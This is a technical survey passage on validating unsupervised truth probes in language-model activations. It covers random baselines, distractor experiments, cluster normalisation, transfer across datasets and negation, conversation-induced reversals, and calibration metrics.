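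Shafran and Geva used these findings to build "causal probes". For each concept and layer, they averaged $G$ over many contexts and took the 128 directions with the greatest capacity. They then trained a labelled linear probe, projecting its weights into the space of those directions after every training step. The median steering score, which combines expression of the concept with fluency, rose by 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. Median classification accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. So most of the information that the ordinary probes used was also available in directions that affect the output, and the projection removed much of the part of the probe that didn't affect it, with little loss of accuracy. However, plain mean differences often steered about as well as causal probes, so someone who only wants a direction for steering may not need the extra computation.

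None of the unsupervised objectives contains $J$, so CCS, principal components and k-means all share this weakness. K-means and the top principal component may have an advantage where they come close to the true mean difference, but that is a guess from the supervised results. The remedy could carry over more easily, because computing $G$ requires the model's output but no labels. One could project the activations onto the high-capacity directions and run CCS on the projected activations. Shafran and Geva tested only supervised probes, so it is unknown whether CCS would stay accurate. Even if it did, high capacity would show only that the model responds to movement along the direction, which it may do for reasons unrelated to truth.

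## Baselines and distractor checks to run before intervening

Investigators should compare the probe with simple baselines and test it for distractor features before trying steering or ablation. These checks take less work, and intervention results are hard to interpret if the probe has found nothing or has found the wrong property. For example, if a probe has learned which of two irrelevant words ends the prompt, ablating its direction will probably leave the model's answers unchanged, and an investigator could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use truth to choose its answers.

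### The random-probe baseline

Investigators usually use the test labels to choose the sign of a CCS direction, so a probe with raw accuracy $a$ gets a score of $\max(a, 1-a)$, which is never below one half. This raises the expected score of a probe that guesses each answer at random only slightly, to about $0.5 + 0.4/\sqrt{n}$ on $n$ test questions, or 54% with 100 questions and 51% with 1,000.

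Random directions classify statements as true or false better than chance once their signs are chosen to maximize accuracy. If true and false statements lie apart in activation space, almost every direction captures some of the gap. About half of random directions point toward the true statements and half toward the false ones, so their raw accuracies might be 70% and 30% equally often, which averages 50%. After the sign choice, they all score 70%.

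The size of this effect depends on how prominent truth is. Let $s$ be the share of the variance in the differences between pair members that comes from truth. If the two answers are equally common and the remaining variance is normal and spread evenly over many dimensions, the average accuracy of a random direction after the sign choice is

$$\frac12 + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{s}.$$

This gives 53% for $s = 0.01$, 60% for $s = 0.1$ and 75% for $s = 0.5$. Real activations don't meet these assumptions exactly, but the formula shows why 50% is the wrong baseline.

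Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, measured the baseline with randomly initialised, untrained CCS probes. He used UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions, and GPT-J, a model trained only to predict text. He kept only datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached 90% accuracy. On some of these easy datasets, random probes averaged 75%. CCS still beat what lucky random probes would achieve, though in Roger's view "not by a huge margin". Collin Burns, first author of the original CCS paper, replied that a rise from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the error rate by a factor of five. He also doubted that random probes do this well on most models and datasets, and recalled near-chance results in one setting he tried. But he agreed that future work should use the random-probe baseline, and he took the random probes' high scores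 as further evidence that truth can be prominent in activations.

An investigator can draw several hundred random directions, give them the same normalisation and free choice of sign as the trained probe, and count how many perform as well as it does. The random directions should also get the benefit of any other choice made with labels. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, for example, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) probed the layer where CCS did best on their unmodified maths problems. That layer was not chosen to favour random probes, so a stricter comparison would let them use their own best layer.

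Random directions cannot rule out superficial cues, because a probe may outperform them by detecting a cue such as prompt length. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) therefore adds classifiers that use only prompt length or special tokens. Its probes are supervised mean differences between test and deployment contexts, and its random controls come from a normal distribution matched to the trained probe's statistics. Both controls would work equally well for unsupervised probes.

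Another baseline, which needs no labels, is the CCS loss of a probe that outputs 0.4 for every text. This loss is $0.4^2 + (0.4 + 0.4 - 1)^2 = 0.20$, the lowest possible for a constant output. Roger found that trained probes sometimes had a higher loss than this on held-out pairs, because they assigned high probabilities to both "Yes" and "No", or low probabilities to both. Their accuracy could remain high, since the right answer usually got the higher probability. Burns considered accuracy more important than loss, and pointed out that an unsupervised method can always include the examples of interest in its training data. Still, a probe that fails this test hasn't found a direction with the consistency that CCS optimizes for.

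### What the pairs, the normalisation and the seed contribute

A probe may beat random directions for reasons that have little to do with its objective. In the original tests, the top principal component did nearly as well as CCS, which Farquhar and colleagues take as a sign that much of the accuracy comes from the contrast pairs. They also compared the two methods' predictions question by question. Two independent classifiers with 80% accuracy would agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of questions. In every case, CCS and the top principal component agreed more often than independence would predict. Finding the same direction with both methods is therefore only weak evidence that it represents truth, because both may pick out whatever feature is prominent.

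The normalisation works best when "Yes" is the right answer about half the time. Suppose true texts lie at $+1$ along some direction and false ones at $-1$, and "Yes" is right for 90% of the questions. The "Yes" texts then average $+0.8$ and the "No" texts $-0.8$. CCS subtracts these means, which leaves a typical pair at $+0.2$ and $-0.2$ and shrinks their separation from 2 to 0.4. If "Yes" were always right, the separation would be zero. An investigator without labels can't check this balance directly.

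Canavan and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B on proposed solutions to school maths problems. CCS and the top principal component did much worse when trained only on correct solutions, as the arithmetic predicts, but training only on incorrect solutions did not make them worse, which the arithmetic does not explain. A second task was to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones. When 99% or more of the training examples were safe, no unsupervised method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75.

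The accuracy of a CCS probe also depends on its random seed. The usual practice of keeping the run with the lowest loss out of ten hides this variation. Schouten and Bloem trained 30 probes per dataset on Llama-2-7b. On statements about cities, the runs scored 98% or 99%. On SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the median at the answer token was 86%, but runs ranged from 49% to 90%. On another dataset, they ranged from 48% to 94% at the full stop. Accuracy varied most on datasets where no single eigenvalue in their method stood out, which means the contrast pairs had not isolated one feature.

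Probes with similar accuracies can also have different directions, so it helps to compare their weight vectors. Roger did this for ten runs on each dataset and found large cosine similarities. He regarded 0.4 as already high in spaces of 1,024 and 4,096 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.03 or less. If the directions differ between runs, a causal test of one is weak evidence about the others. Even runs that agree may all have found a distractor.

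### How a distractor can satisfy the objective

The proof that any yes-or-no property can reach zero CCS loss relies on outputs of exactly 0 and 1, which a sigmoid only approaches. A second theorem by Farquhar and colleagues covers ordinary probes. It applies to any trained probe and any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question mentions a city. If each of the probe's two probabilities is replaced with one minus itself only where the probe's answer doesn't match the property, the altered probe classifies questions by that property and has the same loss as before.

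Replacing each probability p with 1 − p turns a pair at 0.9 and 0.2 into 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency term is 0.01 in both cases. The original confidence term would change from 0.04 to 0.01, because it is small only when one of the probabilities is near zero. Farquhar and colleagues use a symmetric version that squares the smallest distance from either 0 or 1, which is 0.01 for both pairs.

At first, some distractors seem impossible for a linear probe to learn. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues ended half the prompts with "Banana" and half with "Shed". Both prompts in a contrast pair end in the same word, so a direction that encoded only that word would give them the same score and violate consistency.

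Laurito and colleagues, who proposed cluster normalisation, suggest as an explanation that a model may represent combinations of features along their own directions. If we code the answer as $+1$ for "positive" and $-1$ for "negative", and the word as $+1$ for "Banana" and $-1$ for "Shed", their product is $+1$ for "positive … Banana" and $-1$ for "negative … Banana", with the signs reversed for "Shed". The two texts in each pair therefore have opposite signs. Each word occurs equally often, so the product averages zero over the "positive" texts, and subtracting their mean doesn't remove it. A probe along this direction has a low loss, but its predictions depend only on the word.

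### Experiments with planted distractors

Farquhar and colleagues ran the Banana/Shed experiment on film reviews, mainly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2022, and trained probes from 50 seeds. The unsupervised probes classified the original reviews well, but their accuracy fell to 50% when the extra words were added. The top principal component and k-means predicted the inserted word with high accuracy, and many CCS runs predicted it perfectly. Logistic regression with labels could still classify the reviews, so their sentiment was still decodable but no longer the most prominent feature.

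The outcome depended on the data and the model. On topic classification, the top principal component and k-means mostly still tracked the correct answer, because the difference between the two choices was more prominent than the distractor word. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, was also less affected by the distractor word.

A more realistic distractor is someone's opinion. In the next experiment, the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then gave her verdict on the review, chosen at random. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's verdict rather than the review's sentiment, and this time CCS did so consistently across seeds. One statement of her opinion was enough to produce this result in Chinchilla and T5, while T5-FLAN-XXL required several. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may detect whether the word in her verdict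 matches the word in the proposed answer, which is again the product of two features, rather than represent her opinion. Replacing "Alice thinks it is positive" with "Alice loved it" would help distinguish these explanations.

A third experiment left the opinion implicit. Worked examples in the prompt showed Alice classifying texts correctly unless they were about companies, which she refused to label as such because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS runs on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answers on texts about companies while doing well on other topics. The other unsupervised methods were mostly still correct, and the effect didn't appear on T5-FLAN-XXL. This result is harder to interpret because each text ended with a sentence of the form "Alice says 'Choice 1'", and a probe for truth should arguably classify that sentence as true if Alice would say it.

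Even ordinary prompt wording can affect unsupervised probes. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, telling Chinchilla to interpret questions literally improved the probes, especially the top principal component and k-means, although the correct answers stayed the same. The differences between prompts were less systematic in the other models. Farquhar and colleagues see no principled way to choose the best prompt without labels.

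These experiments motivate two proposed sanity checks, which are to modify the prompts and to score the probe on properties other than knowledge as well as on the correct answers. If an investigator assigns a distractor at random, a probe that follows it perfectly scores 50% on truth and is easy to spot. In natural data, the distractor may be correlated with truth. If the two agree on 80% of examples, a probe that follows only the distractor still scores 80%. Scoring it on the remaining 20% distinguishes it from a probe that follows truth, because it gets all of those examples wrong.

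These experiments refit the probe on the modified data, so they test whether the method tends to pick up distractors. An investigator should also test an existing direction by keeping it fixed and applying it to prompts that differ only in the distractor. If the score changes substantially, the direction carries information about the distractor, even if it came from training data without planted features.

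The most recent tests use more natural data. Canavan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems and added one irrelevant feature at random. When they added a character's agreement with a solution to the prompt, most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points with extra punctuation and less than 2 with a change of tense. Even when they asked in the prompt whether political statements were factually correct, every method except ensembles of principal components matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness. A probe trained with labels on simple number comparisons failed in the same way, so a few easy labels don't solve the problem.

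The opposite failure occurs when the intended concept isn't prominent. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for labels the model finds mutually predictable, using the model's output instead of a probe. When the task was to compare pairs of poems according to a hidden preference for those that mention the sun, the method did no better than chance with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. An unsupervised probe could fail for the same reason, so its failure doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. All the models in these distractor tests date from 2024 or earlier, and the results may differ for newer ones.

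### Cluster normalisation as a remedy

The Banana/Shed example shows why it helps to normalise within groups of similar pairs. Averaging a pair cancels the answer but leaves the word, so the groups should correspond to the two words. Within the "Banana" group, the product of answer and word is $+1$ for every "positive" text, so subtracting the mean of those texts removes it.

Laurito and colleagues used a clustering algorithm that doesn't need the number of groups in advance, and fitted 50 probes per experiment. They repeated the two experiments on film reviews with Mistral-7B, using various pairs of random words in place of "Banana" and "Shed". The figures below are average accuracies on the reviews' sentiment.

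| Distractor and probe | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Random words, CCS | 53% | 77% |
| Random words, top principal component | 51% | 81% |
| Alice's opinion, CCS | 56% | 77% |
| Alice's opinion, top principal component | 68% | 69% |

Logistic regression with labels reached 94% with the random words and 85% with Alice's opinion, so the remedy recovered much, but not all, of the lost accuracy. The remedy barely helped the top principal component against Alice's opinion. The distractors were also weaker to begin with than in the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues. Few CCS probes on Mistral-7B followed Alice's opinion, and Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce the effect of her implicit opinion on any of the three models they tried.

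Laurito and colleagues found that cluster normalisation didn't change the effect of the prompt. On CommonClaim, a dataset of true and false claims, the top principal component scored 66% with the default prompt and 79% with the instruction to read claims literally, whichever normalisation they used. Logistic regression scored 81% with both prompts, so the wording seems to change how prominent the claims' truth is more than whether a labelled probe can decode it. They don't claim to separate the model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

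Cluster normalisation will also miss a distractor that differs between the members of a pair, because it finds groups only through features that survive averaging. On COPA, averaging would largely cancel the contrast between pleasant and unpleasant answers, just as it cancels truth. The method could also remove truth by mistake. If "positive" is the right answer throughout one group, subtracting that group's means erases the separation between true and false, as in the arithmetic for unbalanced data. Canavan and colleagues tried cluster normalisation on part of their data and concluded that it did not meaningfully change their results.

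Laurito and colleagues didn't use steering or ablation in their main experiments, so those experiments don't show whether the model uses the directions found after cluster normalisation.

### Distractors that the model uses

A probe that has found a distractor may still pass an intervention test, because the model may use the distractor too. In the maths experiment of Canavan and colleagues, the character's agreement lowered the accuracy of every method, including those that read the answer from the model's output probabilities, so the model's answers depended on what the character thought. Steering along a direction for that agreement could well change the answers too. In a dataset where the character is always right, such a direction might have a normalized indirect effect as high as that of a truth direction.

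An investigator can test whether a probe direction encodes Alice's opinion or the review's sentiment by varying the two separately. For example, Alice might call the review positive in two prompts, one with a favourable review and one with an unfavourable review. If the direction encodes only her opinion, both activations have about the same component along it, so exchanging these components should change nothing. Exchanging them between two prompts with the same review but different opinions should shift the answer. A direction that encodes only the review's sentiment should give the opposite results. If both exchanges have an effect, the direction probably encodes both.

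This works only for distractors that the investigator has thought of. Burns has suggested that few features behave like truth, so one could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, arguing that representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text, and that each of these sets of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. They expect stricter consistency requirements to exclude crude distractors such as "Banana" but not the beliefs of other people. Since the model may draw on those beliefs when it writes, a direction that represents them could also pass a causal test.

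## Testing transfer to other datasets and contexts

A transfer test fits a probe on one dataset, the source, and applies it unchanged to others, the targets. A distractor that matches truth in the source may not match it in a target, so the test can expose distractors that the investigator never thought of. Like ordinary accuracy, the result is evidence only of decodability.

### What to keep fixed

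The investigator fixes the layer, token position, direction, sign and threshold before looking at any target dataset. Each target should differ from the source dataset in one known way. If the source contains simple statements about cities, one target could keep the grammar and change the topic, for example to translations of Spanish words. Other targets could negate the city statements, join two of them with "and", or put an instruction or a conversation before them. The most useful targets are those where a suspected shortcut would give the wrong answers.

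Training a probe on each dataset and testing it on all of them gives a matrix of accuracies, with a row for each training dataset and a column for each test dataset. The diagonal contains the ordinary accuracies, from training and testing on the same dataset. If a row is low except on the diagonal, the direction found on that training dataset is probably specific to it. If a column is low, none of the probes can easily decode truth on that test dataset. An average over the matrix would hide both patterns. It would also hide any accuracy far below 50%, which means that the probe has reversed true and false.

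Many published tests use each target's labels to refit the probe's sign. A probe that gets 10% of the answers right then appears to get 90% right, so a reversal looks like excellent transfer. The investigator should instead choose the sign once, on the source, and keep it for every target.

Refitting the means is a smaller concession. CCS answers "Yes" when $p(x^+) > p(x^-)$, which is the same as

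$$\theta^\top\big(\phi(x^+) - \phi(x^-)\big) > \theta^\top(\mu^+ - \mu^-),$$

leaving aside any rescaling. The right-hand side acts as a threshold, and it equals the average gap in score between "Yes" and "No" texts. Suppose that on the source this gap is 4 when "Yes" is right and 2 when "No" is right, so the threshold is 3. On a target with the answers "Positive" and "Negative", the gap might be 1.5 or −0.5. With the old threshold, the probe picks "Negative" every time and scores 50% on balanced questions. With the target's own means, the threshold is 0.5 and the probe scores 100%. Refitting the means requires no labels, but it does require a batch of target texts in one format with roughly balanced answers. A good result then shows that the direction transfers, though the complete classifier might still fail on a single new statement. AUROC makes a similar concession, because it doesn't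 depend on a threshold at all.

### Measuring what survives

Suppose a probe has an accuracy of 92% on its source and 84% on a target, and that random directions average 75% on both. The share of its performance that the probe retains is

$$R = \frac{84 - 75}{92 - 75} = \frac{9}{17} \approx 53\%.$$

A baseline of 50% would give $34/42 \approx 81\%$, which includes accuracy that random directions also have. The random directions must keep their signs from the source, as the probe does.

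This ratio is imprecise when the probe is only slightly better than the baseline. With 400 target questions, sampling error in the 84% alone gives a 95% interval for $R$ of about 32% to 74%. A low ratio can also mean that the target is hard. If a probe fitted on the target itself reaches only 85%, the transferred probe has $9/10 = 90\%$ of the advantage available there, so it helps to report both comparisons.

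A comparison with random directions can't show whether the wording of the statements explains the transfer. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) adds a "transfer floor", the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the wording, trained on the source dataset and tested on the target without retraining. Its examples come from the supervised probes of Marks and Tegmark. When the source is number comparisons and the target is Spanish translations, the floor is 49% and the probes reach 97% in both the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, so shared wording does not explain their success. When the source is "larger than" statements and the target is "smaller than" statements, the floor is 0%. The classifier may have learned that a large first number means true, a rule that fails on every "smaller than" statement. The 13B model's probe scores 7%, so it may have learned something similar. The 70B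 model's probe scores 55%, which is poor for a truth classifier but far above the floor.

### Transfer between question-answering datasets

Burns and colleagues trained CCS on each of their ten datasets, which included film reviews, news topics and story endings, and tested it on each of the others. On most datasets, transferred probes did about as well as probes trained on that dataset. Probes trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on transfer, 0.6 points higher than CCS without transfer. Burns and colleagues suggest that the difference between right and wrong answers is especially pronounced in easy tasks. Training on IMDB film reviews and training on DBpedia topics also gave similar results, although the two tasks have little in common.

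These results count against the idea that CCS only learns which answer word is more often correct in each dataset, because the words changed from "Yes" and "No" to pairs such as "Positive" and "Negative". But Burns and colleagues normalised the activations separately for each dataset and chose the sign by its accuracy on each test set, so their matrix cannot show whether the direction's sign reverses between datasets. They also did not compare their results with those from random directions. Choosing the sign this way has remained standard. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* also reports CCS with the best sign for each dataset, and with the best layer.

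In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger trained a single CCS probe on all the datasets that a model could solve, and found no significant loss of accuracy compared with training a separate probe for each. He concluded that CCS finds some property that the datasets share, though not necessarily the model's beliefs.

This result does not strictly imply even that the datasets share a property. Suppose ten datasets have ten truth directions at right angles to one another, and the activations for each dataset vary only along its own. The sum of the ten directions then classifies every dataset correctly, with a cosine of $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$ to each. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that, for supervised probes, a direction that works everywhere may be a superposition of domain-specific directions. Leaving one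 dataset out of the joint training tests this, because the sum of nine such directions would be useless on the tenth. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) ran this test with supervised probes on five instruction-tuned models. Joint training on three datasets improved transfer to a left-out dataset by 31 and 28 percentage points on two targets for Qwen2-7B, and by 42 and 33 points for Mistral-7B. The datasets must therefore share some information about correctness, at least in those models.

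Small changes to the prompt can matter as much as changes of topic. Roger added a few words after the answer, so that the last token no longer revealed it. This had no effect on UnifiedQA. On GPT-J's last layer, adding a full stop changed nothing, but adding "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:" made CCS much worse, while logistic regression with labels did as well as before. The extra words hurt CCS less eight layers earlier. Roger tentatively suggests that the last layer of a model like GPT-J keeps mainly the information needed to predict the next token. If so, a probe's failure at one layer and token position is weak evidence about the rest of the network.

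### Negation and polarity

Negation is a demanding test because it reverses the truth of a statement while leaving most of its words in place. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted supervised probes at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models to statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", then applied them to negated statements. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes were nearly perfect on unnegated statements from layer 4 onward, but between layers 4 and 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. Choosing each probe's sign using the negated statements would have changed this near-complete reversal into an AUROC close to 1. Probes fitted the same way in the middle layers worked well on negated statements.

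A simple model explains how this happens. Let $\tau$ be $+1$ for true statements and $-1$ for false ones, and let $s$ be $+1$ for affirmative statements and $-1$ for negated ones. Suppose the part of the activation that depends on truth is

$$\tau\, t_G + \tau s\, t_P,$$

where $t_G$ is a general truth direction and $t_P$ is one whose meaning depends on polarity, that is, on whether the statement is negated. On affirmative statements the two always occur together, so the mean difference points along $t_G + t_P$. Its score on a negated statement is

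$$\tau\,(t_G + t_P)^\top (t_G - t_P) = \tau\,\big(\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2\big).$$

The probe transfers if the general direction $t_G$ is longer than the polarity-dependent direction $t_P$, and reverses if $t_P$ is longer. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance lies along each. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounted for about 38% and $t_G$ for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers $t_G$ dominated.

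CCS may avoid this problem when its contrast pairs consist of a statement and its negation. Negation flips the signs of both $\tau$ and $s$, so the product $\tau s$ stays the same. The two members then have the same component along $t_P$, and the consistency term penalises a probe that uses it. This is an inference from the objective and assumes that the simple model holds. Schouten and Bloem provide evidence that unsupervised methods can detect the structure. When they extended their eigenvector method to several features, they replicated an earlier finding that truth and polarity share a subspace.

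Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute failures on negation to the model more than to the probe. They trained four kinds of supervised probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B, and all six for its instruction-tuned version. For Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple statements also transferred to statements joined by "and" or "or", to multiple-choice and trivia questions, and to questions about a passage in the prompt. When Bao and colleagues replaced the model's weights with random numbers as a control, AUROC on statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes' success depended on the pretrained weights.

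However, Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as successful generalisation across negation, so a probe barely better than guessing would pass. They also probed each model at only one layer. For Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12, which is close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong in the instruction-tuned version. Some of the apparent differences between models could therefore reflect how far each had separated truth from polarity by the chosen layer. Bao and colleagues leave open whether the models use these directions.

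An unsupervised test of polarity comes from Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*. Each of their pairs has a safe statement, such as "Feminists advocate equality", and a harmful counterpart. They add "Yes" and "No" to both, which gives four texts, and fit CCS. Write $p^+$ and $p^-$ for the probabilities of the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and $q^+$ and $q^-$ for those of the harmful one. A consistent probe should treat accepting one statement like rejecting the other, so $p^+$ should be close to $q^-$ and $p^-$ close to $q^+$. Their two measures are

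$$\text{PC} = \tfrac12\big[(p^+ - q^-)^2 + (p^- - q^+)^2\big]\,\mathrm{sign}(p^+ - q^+)\,\mathrm{sign}(q^- - p^-),$$

$$\text{CI} = p^+ q^+ + p^- q^-.$$

Polar consistency (PC) should be near zero. It is negative if the probe scores the safe statement higher with one answer word and the harmful statement higher with the other. The contradiction index (CI) is high if the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. For $p^+ = 0.92$, $p^- = 0.08$, $q^+ = 0.11$ and $q^- = 0.89$, PC is 0.001 and CI is 0.17. For 0.74, 0.26, 0.84 and 0.46 in the same order, PC is −0.21 and CI is 0.74. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything also has a PC of zero, so PC is informative only alongside CI and accuracy.

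Sadiekh and colleagues applied this to 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters. In the larger models, PC and CI changed little between pairs formed by negation and a dataset that also contained rephrased pairs (by 0.03 and 0.07 on average). Replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" changed them by 0.27 and 0.32. The word "not" was about equally common in safe and harmful statements, so its presence alone could not have separated them. The probe's scores therefore depend on negation, but this isn't a strict transfer test, because Sadiekh and colleagues fitted the probe to the same kinds of statements it scored. They also included only models in which the probe separated safe from harmful statements with at least 62.5% accuracy in at least one group of layers, and selecting models this way requires labels.

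### Long conversations

All of these tests change the statement or the words next to it. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, kept the questions the same and changed what came before them. They worked mainly with Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B. Some questions were generic ones about basic facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and others related to a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). They added "Yes" and "No" to each question, recorded the residual stream at the answer token, and trained a supervised logistic regression probe on generic questions. They then subtracted the probe's score for the other answer from its score for the factual answer and summed the differences over the questions. A negative total means that the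 non-factual answers score higher overall.

Lampinen and colleagues began with a short prompt in which the user declares "opposite day" and the model gives two wrong answers. Gemma's accuracy on generic questions fell from 99% to 12%, and the probe's scores reversed too. They concluded that the direction might represent the answer the model considers appropriate, which is normally the factual one. They therefore added opposite-day examples, labelled according to the facts, to the training data. This remedy needs labels, so adding the same examples to the training data of CCS would not be enough, because both the factual answer and the expected answer satisfy its objective.

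The next test replayed two prewritten conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in the other it talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. Even with the improved probe, the scores for questions related to each conversation reversed, while those for generic questions stayed roughly the same. Gemma's answers also changed, with accuracy falling from 86% to 36% on the consciousness questions and from 78% to 0% on the chakra questions, but staying at 95% on generic facts.

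Several variations suggest that the role the model plays matters more than the topic. A conversation that Gemma itself produced had about the same effect as a replayed one. When two copies of a model argued for and against being conscious, the scores rose and fell as the speaker changed. Science fiction stories on similar themes had much weaker effects. After the chakra conversation, one more exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies moved the scores partway back. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one.

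Lampinen and colleagues then fitted CCS 100 times at the middle layer and kept the 70 runs that classified at least 90% of held-out generic questions correctly in an empty context. In that context, these probes were usually above chance on the conversation-related questions too. After the relevant conversation, they were usually below chance on those questions and often below chance on generic ones. A shifted threshold alone would give about 50% accuracy on balanced questions, so accuracies well below 50% suggest a reversal. The supervised probe still worked on generic questions after the conversation, so the information was present in the activations, along a direction that CCS had not found.

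The study's steering experiment used different, supervised directions, which Lampinen and colleagues fitted to predict, from the activation just before the answer, whether the correct answer was "Yes". In an empty context, steering along such a direction made Gemma more inclined to answer "Yes" to every question. After the chakra conversation, the same steering made it more inclined to answer "No" to the chakra questions, but the effect on the consciousness questions was similar before and after the conversation. So a direction can affect the output, but the sign of its effect can depend on the context, and the sign found in one long conversation may not hold in another.

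Lampinen and colleagues do not claim that the reversals in their probes caused the changes in Gemma's answers. They probed activations after the answer token, too late to affect that answer, and steered at an earlier position, where the representations may play a different role. They also tested only a few conversations.

### What transfer implies about use

Successful transfer makes dataset-specific shortcuts less plausible. If a probe fitted to film reviews also picks the right endings for stories, any shortcut it uses would have to work for both. This is strong evidence that the probe isn't relying on a cue such as an inserted word, but much weaker evidence that it isn't tracking a property such as "most people believe this", which agrees with truth on nearly all the standard datasets.

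But a direction can transfer perfectly even if no later layer uses it. Suppose an early layer represents how familiar a statement sounds, true statements sound more familiar in every dataset, and later layers don't use this information. A probe along the familiarity direction would do well across the whole matrix, but ablating the direction would not change the model's output. The same applies to noise-cancelling weights, which stay accurate wherever the noise has the same structure, even if later layers barely respond to them.

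Ying and colleagues found a supervised direction that transferred across domains but did not steer the model towards correct answers. It classified truth in all their domains, from definitions to sycophantic lies (answers changed to match the user's opinion). They then extracted other directions that each worked in only one domain. They steered Llama-3.1-8B along each direction and measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one on 1,024 factual questions. Steering along the domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07, the opposite of what one would expect from a truth direction. Both effects are small, since a change of 0.05 shifts the odds by about 5%. Ying and colleagues suspect that the general direction mixes factual knowledge with sycophancy, which would put it at a disadvantage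 on factual questions.

Failed transfer is just as ambiguous, because a model may use a direction only in some contexts. It might compute the truth of a statement along one direction when a prompt asks for TRUE or FALSE, and along another when it continues a story. As the opposite-day result suggests, a direction could even fail as a truth probe because the model uses it to select its answers, since the probe's classifications should then reverse when the answers do.

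A general direction may also exist when probes fail to transfer between two datasets. In *The Confidence Manifold*, probes trained on TruthfulQA had an AUROC between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, a test of hallucinations, while probes trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that most of its probes failed on new tasks, and inferred that each task has its own truth direction. But Ying and colleagues found that although probes for other kinds of truth barely beat chance on sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55, a probe trained on all domains together did well on every one.

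They also object to comparing probes by their ordinary cosine, which counts thousands of coordinates along which the activations hardly vary. For two probes $w_A$ and $w_B$, they propose

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the target's activations. This is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target texts. It accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer between their datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Computing it for two CCS probes, one from the source and one fitted on the target, requires no labels. A high correlation would mean that both probes classify the target in much the same way, though both could be following the same distractor.

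The transfer matrix also helps in planning interventions because it shows in which contexts the probe works, fails or reverses. Researchers should report intervention results separately for these three groups. If steering raises the log-odds of "Yes" by 1 in an empty context and lowers them by 1 after a conversation, the average effect is zero even though the direction has a clear effect in each context.

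## Checking calibration and agreement with the model's outputs

CCS outputs probabilities as well as yes-or-no answers. An investigator can check whether these probabilities match how often the probe is right, and compare the probe's answers with the model's own on each question. The probability check is best done first, because an overconfident probe's disagreements with the model can look more important than they are.

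### Calibration and why CCS does not provide it

A probe is calibrated if 80% of the answers to which it gives probability 0.8 are right, and likewise for every other probability. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the $n$ predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by the probability that the probe gives to its chosen answer, and computes

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

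where $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is the average probability in a bin and $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of its answers that are right. The Brier score is the average squared error,

$$\text{BS} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\tilde p(q_i) - y_i\big)^2,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the right answer is "Yes" and 0 if it is "No".

Suppose a probe always gives its answer a probability of 0.99 but is right only 80% of the time. Its ECE is 0.19 and its Brier score is $0.8 \times 0.01^2 + 0.2 \times 0.99^2 \approx 0.196$. If it gave 0.80 instead, its ECE would be zero and its Brier score 0.16. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every question also has an ECE of zero when the answers are balanced, but its Brier score is 0.25, so it is best to report both metrics.

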